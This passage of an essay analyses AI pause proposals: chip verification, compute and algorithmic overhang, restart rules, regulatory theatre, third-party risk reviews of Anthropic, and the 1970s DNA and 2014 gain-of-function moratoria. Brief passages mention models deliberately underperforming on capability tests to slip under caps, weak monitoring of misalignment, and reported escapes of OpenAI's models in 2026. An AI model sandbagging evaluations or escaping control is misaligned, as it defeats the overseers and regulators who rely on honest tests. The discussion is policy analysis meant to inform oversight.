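Hidden chips are a separate problem, because a device in a declared data centre cannot detect chips hidden elsewhere. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips, helped by sales records and the size of most data centres. It calculates that a project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. It also estimates that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power, and *Five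 counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the risk of some covert project overtaking the deal at around 20%.

This kind of cheating differs from that in Gan's model, where the follower secretly restarts its entire programme and catches up within a year. A programme that large would occupy many of the country's biggest data centres, where inspectors would be looking. A small project would be much harder to find, but also slower. In Gan's model, research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so a project with 1% of the follower's chips would do its own research at a tenth of the follower's normal speed. If inspectors can reliably see the large sites, the treaty should last longer than it does in Gan's model. The main remaining danger would be small projects that benefit from better algorithms.

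Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that any such system would still need trust. Each country would have to trust the other's initial declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes, and believe that inspections weren't a cover for spying. He adds that monitoring can show whether a country has broken an agreement but gives it no reason to stay in one as technology, leaders and relative power change. Gan's model supports this point. In the model, the agreement ends because it is no longer worth keeping, even though the inspectors are as good as ever. The model also leaves out false alarms and the security risk of letting a rival's inspectors in, both of which would probably make the agreement end sooner.

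### Talks between Washington and Beijing

By late 2026 the American and Chinese governments were discussing AI, but they had announced no limit on training and no inspections. After a summit in September, the United States said they would hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The American treasury secretary said both leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) found no such commitment in the written statements released after the talks.

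This falls far short of either draft agreement. An incident channel might still help with a future pause, because governments that already report accidents to each other have some practice in sharing awkward facts. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, recommends that the United States use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of verifying them. Preparing would not commit anyone to a pause, but the verification technology is still one or two years away, so governments that wait for a crisis to start work on it would have to negotiate without it.

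### Does calling for a pause sharpen rivalry?

Critics of a pause often say that even proposing one helps the other side. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a pause by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China" and pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion toward superintelligence. That is an argument against pausing alone, but Bostrom's worry that a campaign for a pause could alert governments to AI's strategic value applies even to a joint pause.

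Tan's model and that of Roussel and colleagues seem to disagree about what warnings do. Roussel and colleagues find that greater fear of a catastrophe makes restraint more attractive. In Tan's model, greater fear has no effect on the race, or speeds it up if each side thinks the other is careless. Much of the disagreement disappears if we ask what exactly the warnings persuade a government to believe. In the stag hunt above, a government should hold back if it sees at least a 57% chance that its rival will too. Different messages move that figure in different directions:

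| What the government comes to believe | Confidence in the rival's restraint that it needs |
|---|---|
| Carlsmith's original risks | 57% |
| Rushing is more dangerous for everyone: 70% if we finish first, 80% if they do | 25% |
| The rival is more careless: still 50% for us, but 90% for them | 64% |
| A world led by the rival would be worth nothing | 66% |

Warnings that nobody can control superintelligence make an agreement easier to reach, while warnings about a reckless or tyrannical rival make it harder. Many public statements, including Amodei's case for slowing down but not stopping, include both kinds of warning.

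The table is based on assumed payoffs, and there is little direct evidence of how governments react. Tan observes that the race between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 as experts were raising the alarm, but commercial competition alone could explain that. In the autumn of 2026, after the leading American companies had begun to call for a slowdown, Washington opened its AI dialogue with Beijing and tightened the chip rules against Chinese companies. Neither step can be confidently attributed to the campaign for a slowdown.

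Campaigners who want to avoid sharpening the rivalry can at least ask for a promise to stop if the rival does, with inspectors to confirm it. Such a promise gives the rival more reason to expect restraint, and in a stag hunt each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Demanding that one country stop alone invites the objection that it would hand over the lead.

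## Would progress stored up during a pause make its end more dangerous?

Even a pause that every rival respects will probably end, and by then chips and algorithms may be much better than when it began. If developers could use all the improvements at once, AI might advance as far in a few months as it otherwise would have in years. Bostrom counts this among the ways a pause could backfire. Carlsmith also worries that such a jump could harm a civilisation that has not adapted to the built-up progress, though he supports restraint overall.

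Such a store of unused progress is usually called an overhang. In *Cruxes for overhang*, the research group AI Impacts measures it by how quickly leading laboratories could make their systems more capable if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. A hardware overhang consists of chips that developers could use for larger training runs as soon as a pause ended. An algorithmic overhang consists of better training methods that researchers have found but no developer has yet used in a frontier model.

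### What each kind of pause stores up

Almost all proposals for slowing AI create some overhang, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. What accumulates depends on what the rule restricts:

| What the rule restricts | Hardware overhang | Algorithmic overhang |
|---|---|---|
| Size of training runs | Yes | Yes |
| How capable a model may be | Yes | Yes |
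| Share of compute that goes to capability research | Yes | Little |
| Supply of new chips | No | No |
| Research into better algorithms | No | No |

A rule creates an overhang if it stops developers from using chips or methods that already exist, but not if it prevents new ones from being developed, because developers then use whatever they have. If a rule holds back the release of finished models, those models accumulate, which Larsen and colleagues call a capability overhang.

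Critics of a full stop sometimes prefer pacing for this reason. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt AI and resume later in a worse position, and sees pacing as simply choosing a speed. But pacing can also build up an overhang. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for capability research. They estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. If the cap then ended, the company could return to 64% and more than quadruple its compute for capability research without buying any chips.

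OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a different limit, which Kaplan (2026) discusses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Developers would agree not to push pretraining loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text, below set levels until they could understand and monitor AI better. Larsen and colleagues support the idea but expect a large algorithmic overhang, since companies would keep looking for better methods.

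Companies could also get more out of reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale. Such progress would leave less stored up for the end of the pause, but only because models would keep getting more capable during it.

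### Twelve months and up to 24 times the compute

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year and that spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends have made the computing power used in the largest training runs grow about fourfold a year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability each year with about a sixth of the computation needed the year before.

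Effective compute is computing power multiplied by efficiency. If both trends continued through a 12-month pause on large training runs, developers would end it with up to 4 × 6 = 24 times the effective compute they had at the start. Without the pause, they would have had the same increase but used it gradually.

The total depends on what else stops:

| What happens during the pause | Growth in computing power | Growth in efficiency | Growth in effective compute |
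|---|---|---|---|
| Both trends continue | 4× | 6× | 24× |
| Spending on chips stays level instead of growing | 1.5× | 6× | 9× |
| No new chips arrive | 1× | 6× | 6× |
| Algorithmic research stops | 4× | 1× | 4× |
| Spending stays level and algorithmic research stops | 1.5× | 1× | 1.5× |
| All compute serves customers, but both trends continue | 4× | 6× | 24× |

Serving customers doesn't reduce the overhang, because the chips are still there when the pause ends. The revenue may even increase the overhang by paying for more chips. A company might hesitate to take compute away from paying customers, but probably wouldn't if its rivals were doing the same.

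The sixfold figure is much less certain than the fourfold one. An earlier estimate, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses, was threefold, which would make the combined growth 12-fold instead of 24-fold. When Ho and colleagues compared models trained with similar amounts of computation, the yearly gain ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units on their capability scale. *From AGI to ASI* uses a cautious tenfold estimate for total growth in effective compute.

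The true figure may also be higher now. AP (2026) reported that, according to the evaluation group METR, Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. If algorithms alone advanced twice as fast as Ho and colleagues estimated, they would become 36 times as efficient in a year, and the overhang could reach 144-fold. But outsiders can't check METR's finding in detail. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

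A large overhang alone doesn't show that a pause would backfire. It must also be true that chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, that developers can use the improvements all at once when it ends, and that this jump is more dangerous than steady progress, partly because society would have had no chance to learn from the systems in between. There are serious objections to each of these claims.

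### Would chips and algorithms keep improving?

If companies could not train larger models, they might buy fewer chips. This would do little to shrink the hardware overhang during a 12-month pause, because most of the chips and buildings due that year would already be on order. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes data centres of more than a gigawatt as multi-year projects, and estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. Lower demand would therefore reduce the overhang mainly in longer pauses.

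Algorithmic research might slow sooner, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as a by-product of investment in compute. They conclude that the length of tasks AI can complete must grow in proportion to compute, so slower growth in compute would slow progress from both compute and algorithms. However, their model rules out AI speeding up its own development without more chips. A ban only on large training runs would also free chips for small experiments.

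Small experiments may not be enough to build up useful progress during a pause. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In an example with made-up numbers, a method raises efficiency by 10% in a run of 10<sup>20</sup> operations and quadruples it in one of 10<sup>25</sup>. Researchers who could not do large runs might miss such methods, or store up others that turned out not to work at scale.

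Better training data is easier to stockpile. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better model designs and training recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Companies could keep collecting and filtering data throughout a pause on large training runs.

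If the two gains multiply, they amount to about 44-fold in six years, or less than twofold a year, which is far below the sixfold estimate. The experiments used at most 10<sup>19</sup> operations and only public methods, so they probably miss much of what frontier companies have learned. The results also fit Davidson's point that gains are smaller in small runs. A pause that limited researchers to small runs might therefore store up much less than a 24-fold gain, but a government couldn't rely on that.

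### Would developers catch up all at once?

After a pause, a laboratory might immediately catch up with where it would have been, or it might resume at its old rate and stay behind by the length of the pause. AI Impacts expects something in between. A laboratory learns from each training run how to do the next larger one, so skipping several steps would make the first large run after a pause less effective. Better models also bring in revenue, investors, researchers and useful data, all of which would grow more slowly during a pause.

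Whether developers catch up after a pause matters most when the pause comes early. Suppose a dangerous system is 18 months away at full speed and a 12-month pause begins today. If developers resume at the old rate, the system arrives in month 30. If they catch up as soon as the pause ends, it arrives in month 18, as it would have without a pause, and safety researchers have spent a year studying older models instead of newer ones.

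If the dangerous system is only six months away when the pause begins, it can't arrive before the pause ends at month 12, even with a complete catch-up. A late pause gains some time however large the overhang, which strengthens Bostrom's case for pausing late. But a complete catch-up would also take developers six months of progress past the dangerous level in a single step.

Historical evidence for catching up is weak. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked for cases in which a technology leapt ahead after an interruption and found that they were uncommon. Land speed records showed a partial catch-up that did not last. A commenter on the post suggested the American navy as an example. It built few large ships under the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, while aircraft kept improving, and then went from about 7 aircraft carriers to 61 during the Second World War,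 by the commenter's weighted count.

The researcher doubted that this was an overhang, because a country's naval building depends mostly on the international situation. Another participant pointed out that the war would have caused a building boom anyway. That is a good objection to using the example as evidence about technology, but an AI pause might also end because of a war or a sudden fear of a rival, and governments would then spend heavily to use all the progress that had accumulated.

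### Restart rules and limits on chips

A government could prevent a sudden catch-up by raising its limits gradually. Suppose effective compute normally grows 24-fold a year and a 12-month pause holds it still. If the government then let it grow at twice the normal pace, 24-fold every six months, developers would rejoin their original path one year after the pause ended. They would take two years at one and a half times the normal pace. If the limits rose only at the normal pace, developers would stay a year behind for as long as the rule lasted.

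But a regulator can measure computing power much more easily than it can measure efficiency. If algorithms became six times as efficient during the pause, restarting with the old limit on computation would still allow a sixfold jump on the first day. To prevent it, the regulator would have to cut the limit to a sixth of its old level, for example from 10<sup>26</sup> operations per training run to about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

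The first of those limits is already quite loose. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. A restart rule based only on chips would therefore miss the larger part of the overhang.

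Larsen and colleagues would rather limit algorithmic progress as well, because someone could leak or steal the unused methods during the pause or after it, which would speed up developers who had not paused. Such a limit would be harder to enforce than one on training runs, since a new method can start as an idea and a few small experiments.

A restart rule also works only if someone is still enforcing it when the pause ends. AI Impacts lists ways a limit might suddenly disappear: it might expire without a replacement, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it for fear of a foreign rival. An international agreement could also collapse. AI Futures Project calls the unused compute that would remain "dry tinder" for a very fast takeoff, which is why it proposed its plan to destroy data centres.

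Limiting the supply of chips gives protection even if every other rule fails, because nobody can train a model on chips that don't exist. In the 12-month example, it would cut the overhang from 24-fold to 6-fold. It would do nothing about stored algorithms, and it would leave fewer chips for serving customers and for safety research.

### Is a jump worse than steady progress?

Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a pause harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the extra time does good. If a year of safety research removes a tenth of the risk, as in Bostrom's main example, faster progress would cancel that benefit if it made the eventual system 11% more dangerous. If a year removes 64%, Gan's fitted rate, faster progress would have to make the system almost three times as dangerous. People who expect safety research to be slow should therefore worry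 more about overhang.

Nobody has measured how much danger a jump adds. AI Impacts suggests it could be considerable, because safety researchers probably learn most from the last systems before the dangerous ones, which a jump would skip. Bostrom's late-pause model is based on the same idea. A developer could reduce the loss by stopping again after building a stronger system, to give researchers time to study it.

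Society would also miss the chance to get used to intermediate systems, though one reply is that it hasn't got used to the present ones. Leicht thinks AI is already moving too fast for institutions to keep up, and a pause on training would give schools, courts and companies time to learn from existing models before stronger ones arrive. AI Impacts points out that stopping deployment is different, because society learns to live with AI mostly by using it, although people can learn some of the same lessons from alarming demonstrations.

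Experience with today's models would still prepare people only imperfectly for much stronger ones. If people first learned in practice that AI could run cyberattacks on its own, they could strengthen their defences before facing something worse. A restart in steps, with months of public use at each level, would keep some of that benefit, and more than a smooth, rapid rise over the same total time.

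### Why more compute helps one plan and threatens another

Compute growth during a pause is an advantage in Gan's learn-then-replay model, because the postponed development path then takes 12.5% of compute instead of 50%. It is a problem in Gan's treaty model, because inspectors have less time to catch a cheat.

The two results are consistent, because learn-then-replay assumes that the laboratory obeys the rule and the treaty model describes what happens if a country doesn't. If the laboratory abandoned the plan after its year of safety research and put all its compute into capability research, it would have eight times as much compute for that research as the original path required. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as in the treaty model, the laboratory would advance about 2.8 times as fast as without a pause.

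Slower growth in chips would reduce this danger but make learn-then-replay harder. If compute doubled every 12 months instead of every six, the laboratory would need 25% of its compute at the start of the postponed path and 71% at the end, 18 months later. The share left for safety research would fall to 29% instead of staying at 87.5%.

A government that can inspect its own companies closely therefore has some reason to let chips accumulate and reserve them for safety research. Two countries that don't trust each other have more reason to limit the number of chips, even though that would slow safety research.

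### When dangerous AI fits on ordinary hardware

In the most extreme overhang Bostrom describes, a pause lasts until people can run dangerous models, or even superintelligence, on consumer hardware. Regulators could not then control these systems by watching data centres. This could happen even if chips did not improve, because more efficient algorithms would also reduce the hardware needed.

A rough calculation shows how soon the problem could arise. Suppose that training a dangerous system takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today. One H100 chip, running for a year at 40% of its top speed, performs about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>, so it would need about 8,000 years. The table shows how long algorithms would have to keep improving before the job took only one year:

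| Yearly gain in efficiency | Until 100 H100s could do it in a year | Until one H100 could do it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold, from Patel and Han's small models | 6.9 years | 14 years |
| 3-fold, the earlier estimate | 4.0 years | 8.2 years |
| 6-fold, from Ho and colleagues | 2.4 years | 5.0 years |

An H100 is a data-centre chip, so home computers would reach this point somewhat later, though better and cheaper chips would make it come sooner. The table's estimates also depend on efficiency continuing to improve at the same rate and on a single chip having enough memory. They may overstate how soon small projects could reach this point, since methods that work well only in large runs would help them less. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would require.

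Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. A reader of AI Impacts' post guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips but could run it on about eight. So if someone stole or published a dangerous model, people could use it on modest hardware years before they could train one themselves. A long pause would have to prevent new models and also protect the strongest existing ones from theft.

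A pause enforced only through large data centres might thus last a few years, not the decades that MIRI's draft allows for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that inspectors would have to monitor more and more hardware to detect the same capability. AI Impacts observes that monitoring every training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations is much easier than monitoring every one above 10<sup>20</sup>. MIRI's restrictions on research could make the pause last longer if governments managed to enforce them.

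If governments can't slow algorithmic research, they also need a deadline for ending the pause. After that date, whoever is least willing to follow the rules could restart development first, in secret and with all the stored progress. A government that restarted earlier could still choose the developers, raise the limits in steps and stop again if a system proved dangerous.

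## Could a pause become empty regulation, or never end?

A restart in steps works only if officials can tell when the next step is safe and are willing to take it. Companies might satisfy every rule while the danger stayed the same, or officials might keep a pause going long after it had stopped doing any good. A badly timed or unpopular pause could also leave the public unwilling to try another.

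### Meeting a rule without reducing the danger

Regulators can't measure the chance of a catastrophe directly, so they write rules about things they can count, such as shares of compute, documents and test scores. If companies satisfy those rules without reducing the danger, the result is regulatory theatre. Bostrom worries that this kind of compliance would also crowd out real safety work.

One of the AI Futures Project's proposed rules would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers. A company could evade this rule by selling computing time to another firm, which would use it to generate training data and sell the data back. The compute would appear to serve a paying customer, but it would help improve the company's next model. The group would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

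Compute for safety research can also speed up AI development even when nobody cheats. The group's own modelling assumes that using 25% of compute for safety research advances capabilities as much as using another 5% for capability research. A rule that allows 25% for safety and 5% for capabilities would then advance capabilities as much as 10% would. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as in Gan's treaty model, progress would be about 40% faster than with 5% alone.

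A cap on test scores gives companies a reason to build models that do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project expects auditors to catch this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and by having AI systems check how the company trained it. Tests can also become less useful without any deceit. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research are getting harder to measure. Once the strongest models all score near the top of a test, companies can keep improving them with little change in their scores.

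A risk ceiling limits the danger itself, but it depends on assessors' estimates. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors to judge their AI safe, and thinks it is difficult to build an institution that can resist this pressure. Bias in a risk estimate is also harder to prove than a false compute record, because the estimate is a matter of judgment. In the group's example of a 1% monthly limit for each of three companies, the assessed risk accumulates to about 40%. If assessors under pressure reported half the true risk, the real total would be about 65% even with every company obeying the law.

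### How well can outsiders assess risk now?

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its own models, and METR has reviewed several of them. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development as very low. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that rating.

In its August report, Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do that much harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"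 and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

This is discouraging for a government that wants to set a risk ceiling. Limited capability becomes less reassuring with every new model, and an assessor can't enforce a ceiling using a method that might miss risk above it. The AI Futures Project also pointed out in August that an existing METR risk report contained no numerical estimates, which a ceiling would require.

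Even the point at which a company should start to worry is hard to identify. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the July models carried a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Even with extensive private data, METR could not settle whether they had crossed it. A law that started a pause at such a threshold would depend on that judgment.

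METR's access has varied. The October review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. METR saw far more for its later assessment of how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic made heavy deletions from that assessment, which it said were meant to avoid helping other developers. That motive is reasonable, and a regulator would encounter it at every company.

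In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators such as METR lasting access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work from the same research centre as METR. Gyges notes that accountants generally may not audit people they have lived with or dated.

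METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reports in public, so these ties have not kept it quiet. METR's lack of authority is a stronger objection. It can publish an unfavourable opinion, but only a government could give that opinion the power to stop a training run.

### Pausing too early and warning too soon

Bostrom fears that if a pause comes too early, people will decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have been useful. Suppose a late pause would lower the risk of catastrophe by eight percentage points and an early pause by one. The early pause then does more harm than good if it reduces the chance of getting the late one by more than 12.5 percentage points. If it instead makes the late pause more likely, it lowers the risk by more than one point overall.

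The AI Futures Project gives reasons to expect the second effect. An early slowdown would set a precedent and give officials practice. A government that plans to wait until AI can fully automate coding may change its mind, or may still be debating whether AI has reached that point while AI passes more dangerous ones. All of the group's members want moderate trials, including those who doubt that strict pacing should begin now. A company that had to use 5% of its compute for safety research for a year would lose little if the trial proved useless, and opponents of a later pause would have less to complain about.

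No government has tried an early pause on AI, so nobody knows how the public would react to one. The March 2023 letter is evidence about another of Bostrom's worries, that people whose warnings are ignored will lose credibility if no disaster follows.

In principle, campaigners who warn of an AI disaster should lose very little credibility if one doesn't happen soon. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that AI carries a 10% chance of disaster each year and that it carries none. After one year without a disaster, the listener should still give the warning a 47% chance of being right, and after five years, 37%. Real audiences may be harsher, especially if campaigners seem to have promised a disaster by a certain date, which the 2023 letter did not do.

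About two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In November 2023, governments including those of the United States and China signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park in England. But the mood had changed by February 2025, when the American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

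Yet the statement against superintelligence in autumn 2025 drew more signatures than the 2023 letter had, and in 2026 even Amodei, who thinks a pause in 2023 would have come too early, called for a slowdown. The unheeded 2023 warning didn't prevent later ones from gaining support. But it may have delayed that support, and the escapes of OpenAI's models in 2026 gave people a new reason for concern, unrelated to the earlier campaign.

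### Backlash and charges of regulatory capture

The 2023 letter also had opponents, some of whom wanted stricter rules for AI. Several researchers known for their work on present harms, such as biased systems and low pay for data workers, objected that the letter drew attention away from these problems and towards hypothetical ones.

Other critics suspect that companies ask for regulation to hold back competitors. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting it. Meta competed with those companies, so LeCun had a commercial interest of his own. Two years later David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

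Such a charge can do damage whether or not it is true, but some rules are more open to it than others. A freeze on everyone's capabilities protects whoever is ahead, and a large company can afford lengthy safety reports more easily than a small one. A leading company would gain much less from a duty to publish its safety research, or from a limit on only the largest training runs, which small rivals can't afford anyway. Governments could also choose the assessors themselves and pay them from a levy on the industry.

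Bostrom worries that polarisation could destroy institutions' ability to pass careful, adaptive rules. That would rule out Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit. If one party treats every loosening of the limit as a gift to industry and the other treats every tightening as an attack on progress, the limit will change with elections rather than with the evidence. Carlsmith also worries that a poorly designed attempt at a pause could cause this kind of backlash without making anyone safer.

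### Why a temporary pause might never end

Bostrom describes a swimmer who has resolved to go into cold water but keeps hesitating at the edge. A constant discount rate could explain this only if it were about 50% a minute, and nobody discounts the rest of their life that steeply. People often discount steeply over the next few moments but gently over the distant future, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. In the same way, a government might sincerely plan to launch superintelligence in ten years, find the danger too close when the day came, and postpone the launch by another ten years.

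A pause could also go on indefinitely without anyone being inconsistent, because new people take charge. Suppose a group of 40-year-olds chooses the launch date in their own interest. Each has a 0.2% risk of dying this year, and that risk doubles every eight years. Launching today would carry a 50% risk of killing everyone, and research removes 2% of the remaining risk each year. A successful launch would give people 1,400 more years of life.

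If the people in charge are 40 now, their best plan is to wait about 20 years. By then they will be 60, with a yearly risk of death of about 1.1%, and the risk from launching will have fallen to 33%. But if a new group of 40-year-olds is in charge by then, they will be in less of a hurry and do best to wait another 15 years. If the people in charge are always 40, they will launch only after about 107 years, when the risk is below 6%.

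People who are already old lose most from this. Anyone who cares mainly about humanity's survival might welcome the delay, since the eventual launch is much safer. But even by that standard, further delay is a mistake once another year of research lowers the launch risk by less than the risk added by that year's other dangers. Carlsmith estimates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. The lower figure includes only threats to humanity as a whole, and the higher one includes individual deaths.

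Carlsmith therefore criticises advocates who would lift a pause only after a formal proof of safety or a nearly complete consensus. Such a standard ignores how much another year of waiting would achieve. The 2025 statement's condition of broad scientific consensus could also keep a pause in place if a determined minority of scientists refused to agree.

Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay in most cases. He worries more about a single dominant developer, or an international body with wide freedom to choose when the delay ends. Carlsmith adds a reason an international pause may be easier to start than to end. Within one country, a company can show the regulator its evidence that the next model is safe, including trade secrets. But international inspectors might include citizens of a rival state, who could pass those secrets to a hidden programme. Governments might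 then refuse to hand over the evidence, and without it nobody could approve a restart.

Enforcement might do lasting damage. Bostrom fears that a strong control apparatus would push the world in a totalitarian direction. How strong it must be depends on what needs monitoring. Inspectors can monitor large data centres without paying much attention to ordinary people. Governments would have to monitor researchers and their conversations to be confident that nobody was secretly improving algorithms, and Carlsmith finds this surveillance far more frightening. A longer pause would need more of this surveillance as algorithms improved.

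### The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974–75

Scientists have voluntarily stopped dangerous work before. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. The biochemist Paul Berg had combined DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours with genes from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that living bacteria might take up such DNA and infect laboratory staff, so Berg put off the next step. In 1973 other researchers gave *E. coli* a gene for resistance to an antibiotic, and scientists at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to respond.

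In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published an open letter asking researchers everywhere to observe a moratorium until an international conference had assessed the hazards of recombinant DNA research. The moratorium covered only some of this research, according to Grace's case study of the conference. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and decided, though not unanimously, that the work should resume under strict guidelines. The moratorium had lasted about seven months, and it would have gone on longer if the organisers had required unanimity.

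The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued the guidelines in July 1976, matching the precautions to the danger. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and protective clothing. For some experiments, researchers also had to use bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules. It could also amend the rules, and within a few years experience had shown that the dangers were minimal. Legislators proposed legal controls, but none became law.

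Scientists have since carried out hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. The alarm was false, but Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, argues that raising it won the public's trust because the warning came from the scientists who most wanted to continue the work. This is good evidence that people can give a mistaken warning without being discredited, at least if the pause is short and the rules loosen once the danger turns out to be small.

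Berg doubted that the same approach would work in later disputes, where people had money at stake or had already taken sides. Both conditions apply to AI. The biologists had some commercial interests too, since Stanford University applied for a patent on the technique during the moratorium, but nobody had yet spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it. The NIH could enforce its rules through grants, while companies pay for frontier AI themselves. Biologists could learn safely from experience, because many harmless experiments were good evidence about the next one. A developer who has used one AI model safely for a year has much weaker evidence about a stronger model.

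### The gain-of-function pause of 2014–17

In gain-of-function research, scientists give a virus new abilities, sometimes making it more contagious, to learn how a pandemic might begin. In 2011, news emerged that two teams had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

A longer pause followed a series of accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, one of which may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax. That October the White House stopped federal funding for new studies likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding, federal or otherwise, to stop voluntarily. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten of them.

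Officials had to judge beforehand whether an experiment was likely to produce a more dangerous virus, which left room for dispute. In 2016 the NIH decided that a project to combine parts of bat coronaviruses, carried out partly in Wuhan, fell outside the pause. It made the researchers promise to stop and report if a new virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 the NIH said EcoHealth Alliance, which held the grant, had failed to report such a result promptly. EcoHealth disputed this.

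The pause had no expiry date and was to last until the government adopted a new policy, which took more than three years. Eleven projects stayed on hold for up to three years, and nobody knows whether the delay prevented an accident. From December 2017, officials had to carry out a special review before funding work likely to create a more dangerous pandemic virus, but only a handful of projects went through it. In 2023 Congress's audit office found that the policy still didn't make clear when researchers should anticipate a dangerous result. The main disagreement remained, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another funding pause.

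Neither moratorium became permanent. In both cases, scientists who wanted to resume had a large part in deciding how, and AI companies would press even harder for a restart. But the 2014 pause covered only work that relied on US public funding. Similar research could legally continue elsewhere, so there was never a serious danger of a permanent halt. A pause that blocked frontier AI everywhere would not leave that option. AI regulators would have one advantage, because they can calculate how much computation a training run will use before it starts, whereas biologists often can't predict what a modified virus will do.

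### Expiry dates and restart conditions

Each of these failures calls for a different precaution, and the precautions have weaknesses of their own:

| Failure | Precaution | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Companies meet the rules without reducing the danger | Several measures at once, private tests, and assessors whom companies neither choose nor pay | Nobody can yet measure the danger well |
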